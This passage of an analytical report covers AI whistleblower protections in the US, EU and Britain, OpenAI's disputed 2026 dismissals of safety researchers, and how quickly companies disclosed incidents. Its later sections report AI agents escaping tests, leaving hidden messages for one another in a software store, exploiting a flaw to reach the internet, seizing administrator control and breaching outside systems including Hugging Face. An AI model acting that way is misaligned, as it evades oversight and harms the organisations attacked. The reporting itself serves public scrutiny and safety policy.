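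Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the law. The draft that LawAI examined covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, later said he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes. But the final text is stronger in other ways. It lowers the draft's threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, and it bans contracts as well as policies that prevent whistleblowing. "Illusion" therefore fairly describes what the provision on danger offers most staff, but not what it offers safety testers, whose NDAs can no longer stop them from going to the Attorney General.

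If a covered employee sues, she must first show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge considering a temporary order must also weigh the chilling effect on her colleagues, who may stay silent for fear of consequences. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* nevertheless calls the remedies unclear and predicts expensive litigation, partly because the law does not provide for compensatory or punitive damages.

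SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the reporter on the investigation every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director whom a report accuses. These requirements make reports harder for management to ignore, but the company still investigates itself.

### New York and Illinois

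New York protects more people than California does, through an older law that is not specific to AI. The state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. An early draft had a section on whistleblowers, but the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 did not. Workers can instead rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers employees, former employees and many independent contractors. It protects a report to a supervisor or a public body about a practice that the worker reasonably believes poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. Workers must normally try to tell their employer before they go to a public body, but there are exceptions, such as when the danger is imminent and serious.

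Illinois, like New York, protects disclosures about more than legal violations, though Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only state that does. The general Illinois Whistleblower Act protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The Act applies to AI companies as to any other employer, whatever AI-specific rules the state adopts. Its practical value is limited because most frontier developers do most of their work in California.

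### Europe and Britain

Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act extends the EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to reports of breaches of the act. The people covered by the directive include job applicants, shareholders, volunteers and the staff of contractors and suppliers. Employers cannot remove these rights by contract. Whistleblowers are not liable for revealing confidential information if they had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to expose a breach.

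The directive still requires a breach, but its definition covers acts that defeat the purpose of EU rules as well as acts that plainly violate them. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A company that ignored evidence that its model could escape human control might therefore be breaking the law in the EU, while the same conduct would be reckless but legal in many American states. This is less certain if the company has never released the model, because the duties mainly apply to models on the European market.

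The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. Someone who has reported a breach to the authorities may go public if the authorities take no appropriate action in time, usually within three months. A person may go public at once if she reasonably believes that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with it properly. An engineer could warn the public and explain why under these conditions, but she would be relying on a court to agree afterwards that she had met them.

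In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 lets a worker report a danger even when no one has breached a legal obligation. She must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety is in danger or is likely to be. Section 43J makes any agreement between a worker and her employer void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. Google's lifetime clause therefore could not lawfully stop Andreas Kirsch from making one, but the clause contains no exception, so a worker who had read only her contract would not know this.

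Section 43J probably gives much less help to Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who said she was "ashamed to work at Google", because the act protects disclosures of information and her remark was an opinion. A former employee who publishes a failed safety test might therefore be safer than one who only expresses disapproval of the company, provided she meets the act's strict conditions for going to the press. She must reasonably believe the information to be substantially true, not act for personal gain, and act reasonably in the circumstances. Normally she must also have already told her employer or a regulator, or have had good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The conditions are looser for exceptionally serious matters.

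### The proposed American law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would give AI workers their own federal protection. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors who report one of three things:

- a breach of federal law connected with AI;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced AI system;
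- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill from Grassley and his co-sponsors would protect a worker who reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, or someone at the company with power to act. If the company retaliated, she could complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back and twice her lost pay. No contract could waive these rights, and no company could force her into arbitration before she sought relief.

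The danger standard is much easier to meet than California's. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has long used the danger standard for government employees, and that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe. An engineer who feared that a model would injure three people could qualify for protection.

The bill had not become law by the start of December 2026. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. But on 14 July the Senate voted not to begin debating the defence bill, because Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the overall funding, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block.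 The whistleblower bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

The protections could still become law through the final defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating at the beginning of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Otherwise the whistleblower bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but this need not hurt the bill, which has always had Democratic sponsors. The Great American AI Act, another bipartisan proposal, also contains whistleblower protections.

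Many of the bill's critics want it to pass in a stronger form. AIWI and CARMA's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), a proposal from two non-profits, would remove the words "failure to appropriately respond". As drafted, the bill might require an employee to show both that a danger exists and that the company has handled it badly. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield, the invented developer, finds a dangerous fault in the morning and tells her manager at noon. Larkfield has not yet had time to respond, so its lawyers could argue that she had nothing to report. The phrase also invites disputes about what response is appropriate, since even experts disagree about how to make these models safe.

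AIWI adds that the bill covers former employees and independent contractors but "stops there". It does not clearly protect unpaid advisers, or an outside evaluator's staff if the developer punishes them by ending the evaluator's contract. It also offers no rewards and creates no government office to receive reports, which LawAI had recommended. The bill bars companies from waiving its protections, but not from handing out broad NDAs that fail to mention them. SB 53 at least requires developers to tell covered employees their rights.

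The existing immunity for trade secrets requires a suspected violation of law, whereas the bill protects reports of dangers that break no law. But the bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting. A company could argue that an engineer who gave a senator details of a secret design had misused a trade secret, and so had not acted lawfully. A court might well reject this argument, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to reports of such dangers.

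LawAI warns that an overly broad law could let companies obtain rivals' secrets by hiring their staff, and could help terrorists or hostile states if people published details of dangerous capabilities. The bill addresses much of this concern by not protecting disclosures to the press or competitors. But it lets an employee take a secret to any member of Congress, and not every congressional office can keep sensitive technical information secure. Employees could also abuse the danger standard. A researcher who believes that all frontier AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone might claim protection for reporting almost any training run, and a poor performer might file a safety complaint to become harder to fire. The word "specific" in the standard should exclude a general fear of AI, but companies would still have to pay lawyers to argue the point.

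### One engineer in seven legal systems

Suppose Larkfield's engineer believes the company's newest model can escape its test environment, the sealed set of computers on which Larkfield tries it out. The model has not escaped yet, and Larkfield has broken no law. The table shows whether the law would protect her from retaliation for telling each person, assuming she has reasonable grounds for her belief and works as an employee where the law applies.

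| Law | Her manager | A regulator | An outside evaluator | The press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law today | No general protection | No general protection | No | No |
| California | Yes, if her job covers critical safety incidents and she expects a catastrophe | Yes, on the same conditions | No | No |
| New York | Yes, if the danger to the public is substantial and specific | Yes, normally after trying to tell Larkfield | No | No |
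| Illinois | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, on the same condition | Possibly, if a supervisor there informs Larkfield | No |
| European Union | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law | Only on the same condition | No, unless it runs Larkfield's reporting channel | Only if she suspects a breach and meets the conditions for going public |
| United Kingdom | Yes, if someone's health or safety is likely to suffer | Yes, if the law lists that regulator for the subject | Only under the strict conditions for wider disclosure | Only under the same strict conditions |
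| Proposed US federal law | Yes, if she believes Larkfield has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Yes, on the same condition | No | No |

Her protection depends heavily on what she thinks the model would do after escaping. If she expects it to move around the company's network without causing harm, she has little protection anywhere. If she expects it to shut down a hospital, British, New York and Illinois law would probably protect a report to her manager. In California she would also need to expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who is unsure how bad the consequences would be therefore has less protection in California than a colleague who honestly expects a disaster, even if the unsure engineer has better judgment.

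An outside evaluator may be best able to tell whether she is right, but few of these laws would protect her if she reported to one. She would need Larkfield's permission to talk to the evaluator, or would have to ask a regulator to consult the evaluator.

### Testimony to a legislature

A private NDA does not excuse an American witness from answering a congressional subpoena, which is a legal order to testify. Refusing to answer a committee's questions can be a crime. Witnesses who want to speak but fear their former employer sometimes ask a committee for a "friendly" subpoena, so they can show they had no choice.

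Voluntary testimony is riskier. No general federal law protects a private employee who offers to tell Congress about a danger that breaks no law, and her employer could threaten to sue or dismiss her. A court might refuse to enforce an NDA against her on public-policy grounds, but she couldn't count on that. Whistleblower Network News' *Senator* quotes Grassley's complaint that NDAs inhibit people "coming to Congress to talk about it". His bill would protect testimony in a congressional investigation and private conversations with any member. Some people testify despite the risk, as former Facebook director Sarah Wynn-Williams did before a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 while Meta's arbitration order against her was in force.

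Some state laws protect employees who warn legislators. New York's section 740 counts Congress and state legislatures as public bodies, so it protects employees who tell them about a substantial and specific danger. California's section 1102.5 protects testimony to a public body that is holding a hearing, but only if it concerns suspected violations of law. In Britain, parliamentary privilege prevents courts from using evidence given to a parliamentary committee against the witness, and punishing someone for giving such evidence is a crime.

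### Reports to authorities and warnings to the public

In the United States, these laws protect people who inform the government or their own managers, but offer very little protection to people who inform the public. The European and British exceptions for the press apply mainly when the usual channels have failed or the danger is urgent. Legislators have a good reason for this preference, because a regulator can examine a dangerous detail without revealing it to terrorists or competitors. But a report to an authority helps only if the authority understands it and is willing to act, so the right to make one is of little use to an employee who thinks the government is too slow or too friendly with her company.

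Reports to authorities may never reach the public. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public-records law, according to the digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53 Artificial Intelligence Models*. The Attorney General could therefore hold detailed evidence of a dangerous model while the engineer who supplied it tells journalists only that she is worried. Her vagueness in public would then be poor evidence that she had nothing specific to report. If she said publicly that she had given the Attorney General the details, listeners would at least know that she claimed to have told someone who could check them. But SB 53 does not clearly protect her from retaliation for saying even that.

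## What happens to insiders who speak, and how many stay silent?

An employee deciding whether to speak will probably think about what happened to colleagues who tried. At OpenAI in late 2026, the obvious examples were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the safety researchers the company dismissed that October. Both sides have since argued their case in public, but outsiders still do not know what, if anything, the three did wrong.

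### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their work in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. Much of that work concerned the chain of thought, the written notes in which a "reasoning" model works through a problem before it answers. People or other software can read these notes for signs that the model is planning something it should not, and researchers call a model "monitorable" if this works. Korbak investigated why OpenAI's newest models, the Astra class, had become harder to monitor. He was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined the Hugging Face attack. Balesni tested models for misbehaviour and helped with the same investigation. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and coined the term "pacing"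 for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up.

The events that led to the dismissals began with an argument about model design. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing models that would reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal that the industry avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it on an internal OpenAI channel, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times, Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy. Korbak was in touch with Greenblatt too, because METR had hired Greenblatt to help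 read the logs of the attack. They used OpenAI's messaging system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", but within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers, among others, to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that Greenblatt was behind the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages to him. They found that some of the researchers had set these messages to delete automatically. A week later, on 1 October according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed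 them.

The three researchers say they received no written explanation of what information they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, and added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang said the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email.

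In their letter, published on 8 October, they denied being the source for The Information and said the article had damaged their campaign for companies to agree limits on models that nobody can monitor. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies on outside investigators while the company was still working them out, and that Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang, they said, had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to keep its models monitorable, and to tell staff clearly how they may work with outside safety groups.

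OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed about monitorability and was still committed to outside assessors. Its research leaders wrote, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," and said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, according to Financial Express. The company told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, KJZZ reports. It later described a "pattern of misconduct", again without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

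A spokeswoman's comments to the *Wall Street Journal* made the reasons for the dismissals harder to follow. She said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox. If so, OpenAI must object to what Wang did with that access, or to something else it has not made public.

OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, who received it or whether it did any damage. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it related to the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The researchers mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

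On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The deadline was 13 November. By the start of December, the press had reported no reply, no lawsuit by the researchers and no official finding. The Democrats could only request answers because, as the minority, they could not issue a subpoena on their own. They will be able to do so when they take control of the House in January.

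### Why outsiders cannot settle the dispute

The researchers may have passed on secrets that OpenAI was entitled to protect. Or OpenAI may have used its security rules as a pretext to get rid of three critics. It is also possible that the investigators made an honest mistake. Balesni said part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

Both sides would find it harder to produce documents here than in most employment disputes. If the leak concerned the design of a model, OpenAI could not describe it in public without revealing the secret to its rivals. The company also says it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers presumably remain under their confidentiality agreements and so cannot publish their messages to METR to show that these were harmless. Some of the Signal messages no longer exist. Korbak may well be right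 that disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, but a leaker would have used them too.

The public statements do little to settle the matter. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not. An innocent person might well do this, but so might a guilty one who expected the company's lawyers to advise against replying. OpenAI's support for the letter's recommendations is equally weak evidence. Mowshowitz observed that the company would have expressed strong support whether or not it was sincere. Economists call this cheap talk, a claim that the speaker gives up nothing to make and the listener cannot check.

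The timing looks bad for OpenAI. Two days before the dismissals, its president had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI then dismissed its own point of contact for such an evaluator. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats this as evidence that voluntary promises are worth little. The authors help AI whistleblowers and favour stronger rules. The timing can also support OpenAI, since a company that only wanted to silence its critics could have waited for a week when fewer people were watching. Mowshowitz, who distrusts OpenAI's account, still thought that firing the three employees for their advocacy would have been "deeply stupid". But companies do make stupid decisions, so this supports OpenAI only a little.

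OpenAI also had reasons to worry about security. On 13 October the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. No public evidence links him to the three researchers. His case makes it more believable that OpenAI was seriously hunting for leaks, but nervous investigators are also more likely to mistake an ordinary privacy setting for a sign of guilt.

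The dismissals would look much more like a pretext if other employees OpenAI questioned had also used disappearing messages with outsiders, but had never criticised the company and kept their jobs. OpenAI's account would be more convincing if it had dismissed uncritical staff for the same conduct. Only OpenAI has the records of how it treated these employees. A judge could order it to produce them, but the researchers may struggle to bring a case that gets that far. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there probably should not be one.

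Colleagues may become more cautious whichever side is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is an interested party relaying private conversations, so his report is modest evidence. But if employees don't know which act led to three people losing their jobs, the only sure way to avoid it is not to talk to outsiders at all.

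In November OpenAI introduced some rules on contact between employees and outside assessors, as part of a pilot programme that places staff from four outside organisations inside the company. Only employees on a pre-approved list may speak freely with the assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the list. Employees now have a clearer idea of what is allowed, but one who is not on the list and wants to report her manager also knows that the company will hear about it.

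### Other disputed dismissals

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the company was really punishing him for taking concerns about its security to the board. OpenAI replied that those concerns had not led to his dismissal.

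Office politics may also have played a part. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had helped remove Altman in November 2023. About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board bring Altman back, but Aschenbrenner appears not to have signed, according to Transformer. So even if the leak was a pretext for firing him, his warning about security may not have been the real reason.

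Aschenbrenner was better placed than the three researchers in one respect, because OpenAI told him exactly what he had done and he could argue in public that the document was harmless. Mowshowitz thinks this made the company look worse, and suggests it may have influenced how OpenAI handled the 2026 dismissals. If he is right, OpenAI's vagueness in 2026 is poor evidence that it lacked a good case, because a company with a good case might also have learned to keep quiet.

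Ryan Beiermeister, an OpenAI vice-president responsible for product policy, lost her job in January 2026. She had opposed the planned launch of an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI dismissed her on the grounds that she had discriminated against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement, even though it involves no secret technology, because companies also keep personnel complaints confidential.

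In a similar dispute, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued in California in June 2026. He claims that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) also reports his claim that the company's leaders targeted him because he tried to put safeguards on Grok. The complaint gives only Kim's side, and his reputation is partly at stake because he now runs a think tank on AI safety. But the case could force both sides to produce internal documents and testify under oath, unless they settle or it goes to arbitration.

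Companies can also pressure the people insiders talk to. In 2025 OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit brought by Musk, subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, the founder of a small watchdog group called the Midas Project. According to Fortune (2025), Johnston said the subpoena amounted to a demand for a list of everyone the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring, including journalists, congressional offices and former employees. OpenAI may have had a legitimate interest in whether Musk was paying its critics. Still, a former employee who had spoken to Johnston in confidence could have learned from the subpoena that OpenAI might find out.

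### Critics who kept their jobs

Many insiders have criticised the industry openly and kept their jobs. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower AI development. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes some of the signatories as "top staffers". Wang put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of everyone who works for a frontier developer. According to the three researchers' letter, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

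A company could hardly dismiss several hundred people at once, and these employees were asking the government to act rather than accusing their managers. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of pacing themselves. Signing was therefore much less dangerous than complaining alone about a failed safety test.

Some individuals have also gone further with no obvious penalty. Neel Nanda, who signed the *Right to Warn* letter while working at Google DeepMind, was still leading a research team there a year later. Korbak and Balesni had posted blunt criticism of OpenAI and dire estimates of the risk from AI before their dismissal. Mowshowitz, a critic of the company on this issue, credits it with long allowing its staff to post provocative things.

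These critics mostly gave opinions or made requests without revealing what they had seen at work. OpenAI's disputes with Aschenbrenner and the three researchers were about information they had allegedly shared or mishandled. This pattern fits OpenAI's claim that it welcomes criticism and punishes only breaches of its rules on information. It also fits the suspicion that OpenAI enforces those rules more strictly against critics, since staff who work closely with outsiders will often come close to breaking them. Either way, an employee would reasonably conclude that it is safer to tell the public how worried she is than to explain why. The public then has very few facts for testing the many strong opinions it hears.

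The signatures on that letter suggest how much employment status matters, since most of the former employees gave their names but Nanda was the only current employee who did. Thirteen people are far too few to support a general rule, and all of them had agreed to sign, by name or anonymously. Still, the current employees among them had the most recent information, and nearly all were unwilling to put their names to a letter that contained no secrets.

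### Measuring silence in other industries

The number of people who stay silent is hard to measure because nobody sees what they would have said. Researchers can estimate it when a law frees some people to talk and leaves others bound. The economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr used this method in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*. After the #MeToo movement, California, Illinois and New Jersey restricted the use of NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct at work, such as sexual harassment. The economists examined reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars.

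They compared changes in reviews in those states with changes elsewhere, focusing on industries where NDAs are common. The comparison is needed because #MeToo may have made people everywhere more willing to complain. Average ratings fell by roughly 5% relative to the comparison group, which would take an employer from 3.5 stars to about 3.3. Employers had probably not become worse overnight, so the likely explanation is that people with bad experiences had been keeping them to themselves.

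The reviews were anonymous, and many of the complaints would have been lawful even before the change. This suggests that NDAs also deter people from discussing things they are legally free to discuss. The missing information was mostly negative, so job-seekers had been getting a more favorable picture of the companies than staff had. If AI companies' NDAs work the same way, the public is missing more bad news than good news about those companies.

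The 5% figure should not be applied to AI companies, because the study is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size there. The figure averages over all reviewers, including people who were content or had nothing to reveal, so the effect on those with serious complaints could be much larger. The state laws also dealt with unlawful treatment of workers, while an AI engineer may want to describe a dangerous model that breaks no law. She may stand to lose millions of dollars in shares, and at OpenAI a special version of ChatGPT may search her messages after a leak, which suggests she would be more cautious than a typical Glassdoor reviewer. But she can find another job more easily than most people, may already be rich, and may believe that millions of lives are at stake, all of which would make her bolder.

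In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and tried to identify who first exposed each one. Employees accounted for about 17%, compared with roughly 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC, even though catching fraud is part of the auditors' and the SEC's work.

In 82% of the cases where the whistleblower's name was known, she said that the company had dismissed her, pushed her to resign or significantly changed her duties. The economists were surprised that any employees talked at all. The figure relies on the employees' own claims, and some of the companies would surely have disputed them, as OpenAI does. It also leaves out anonymous whistleblowers, who were presumably harder to punish, and people whose managers listened and quietly solved the problem. It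 therefore doesn't mean that an AI engineer who raises a concern has an 82% chance of losing her job.

The same study suggests that money can persuade people to speak. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health-care companies often bill the government, and American law lets a person who reveals fraud against the government claim part of the money recovered. AI engineers generally have no such reward for reporting a dangerous model, while their company shares give them a financial reason to keep quiet.

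*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later paper by the same three economists, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. The estimate comes from comparing former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002, with other companies. The former clients had to find new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny, so frauds that had already begun were more likely to be discovered. Some employees probably knew about or suspected the frauds that stayed hidden at other companies. The Hugging Face attack similarly led outsiders to look for other incidents at OpenAI, but one company's experience cannot provide an estimate for the industry.

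Fraud is also easier to prove than most dangers from AI. Investigators can compare a company's accounts with its bank records, and almost everyone agrees that false accounts are wrong. But two competent engineers may look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Some AI insiders may therefore stay silent because they are unsure or unconcerned, and a study of proven frauds cannot show how many.

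### What is known about AI staff

There is little public survey evidence on whether AI company staff know about or trust their employers' reporting channels. Some indirect evidence suggests distrust. When OpenAI's board commissioned an investigation of Altman's conduct after his brief removal, employees had no confidential way to share information with the investigators, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Transformer. People also spoke anonymously to Axios about the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some may have tried internal channels first and found them useless, while others may have trusted the channels but also wanted the public to know.

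An engineer can't use press reports of retaliation to estimate how likely her own company is to punish her for raising a concern, because the reports leave out an unknown number of employees who were punished and of employees who were treated well. A dismissal is reported only if the employee talks about it, and someone who has signed a secret exit agreement can't. Employees who raised a concern and got a good response seldom make the news either.

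A useful survey would ask staff whether they know of a reporting channel, whether they would use it, and whether they have held back a safety concern in the past year. The last question matters most because it would measure silence directly and separate worried employees from those with nothing to report. An independent organisation would have to run the survey, since people who distrust their employer are unlikely to admit it in a company survey. Even then, the most frightened employees might not reply, so the results would probably understate how many stay silent.

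## Have AI companies known more than they told the public?

Victims, parliaments and lawsuits sometimes reveal what a company knew even when its employees stay silent. Outsiders can then compare what its staff knew with what it had told the public. In 2026 several developers had to explain incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, interfered with other people's systems during tests or training. These incidents are the best available check on whether developers understate the problems they see.

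### How long the public waited

The last column of the table shows how long after the event the company discovered it, and how long after that the public learned of it. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public learned | Who disclosed it first | Time to discover, then to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, with warning signs from late May | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face | 9 days, then 1 day |
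| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | About 23 September | Australia's prime minister | Up to 54 days, then about 42 days |
| OpenAI agents take over a German-language wiki | From May | Unknown day, "weeks" before publication | 4 September | Outside researchers, through Reuters | Unknown; three to four months in total |
| OpenAI agents misuse US government sites | "Summer" | Unknown | 25 September | OpenAI or the *New York Times*, on the same day | Unknown |
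| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | About three to four months for the earliest, then 6 days |
| Meta's model hacks real systems in a test | Unknown | Unknown | By 26 August | Unclear, though Meta has reported it | Unknown |
| Google's model escapes a test | Unknown | Unknown | By early October | Unclear, though Google has reported it | Unknown |

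Meta announced its incident in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Common Dreams lists Google among the companies that reported models escaping supposedly isolated tests in 2026 and targeting real systems. Without the missing dates, nobody can tell whether either company disclosed promptly.

In all three cases with reasonably complete dates, more time passed between the incident and the company's discovery of it than between discovery and publication. The companies were therefore also unaware of some of what the public did not know. An executive who says in good faith that there have been no other incidents may be unaware of them because the company has not looked.

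The table also includes only incidents that became public, which probably makes the delays look shorter than they are. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and is searching about 50 petabytes of data for more. Most of those organisations have not been publicly named. OpenAI says a notice does not necessarily mean there was a security incident, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026). Altman said in September that the Hugging Face incident was "still the most severe event we've seen". Outsiders cannot check that without OpenAI's records, which the company had not finished reading at the time.

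### Reasons for waiting

Companies have several good reasons to delay an announcement. Early findings are often wrong, so engineers need time to investigate. Victims of a break-in should hear about it before the press does and have time to fix the weakness before anyone describes it publicly. Some details would also show criminals how to repeat the attack. But a company may also wait because the news would spoil a product launch, help someone who is suing it or strengthen the case for regulation.

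A company may delay a public announcement to protect the victim or to protect itself. When it told the victim is better evidence of its motive. Concern for the victim's security is a reason to tell the victim quickly and the public later, so a company that delays telling both needs another justification.

### The warnings before Hugging Face

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that OpenAI's own agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says it found this out the same day, and it told the public the next day. Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The ten days in Tom's Hardware's headline, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, are counted from the start of the attack, so they include nine days in which OpenAI says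 it did not know its agents were responsible. If that is true, concealment did not cause that part of the delay.

The earlier warning signs are more troubling. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of August 2026 that agents in training had begun in May to leave messages for one another in an internal software store called Artifactory. By 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet without permission, and around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to a test of the models' hacking skills and decided that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. The responders took it offline and made repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again a day later.

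Whether "OpenAI knew" depends on whose knowledge counts. Some employees had seen agents break the rules in May, but the report says that the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the message board in early July. A large company can have all the evidence of a danger without any one person putting it together. Still, someone who relied on OpenAI's public statements in June would not have known that its agents had already reached the internet without permission.

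The public learned of the message board on 5 August and of the missed alarms on 26 August, three months after the internal team's observation. OpenAI (2026) had promised in its first statement to publish a technical report once it finished its review. Fortune (2026) reported that when journalists pressed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for details on 23 July, he said the company was still investigating. The eventual report supports this explanation fairly well, because it ran to 37 pages and described mistakes that OpenAI could have left out.

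According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI limited the outside check on that story by asking METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the alarms of May and June. The narrower task may have helped the reviewers finish sooner, but it means the public has little besides OpenAI's own report on who knew what before the attack.

### The Medicare portal

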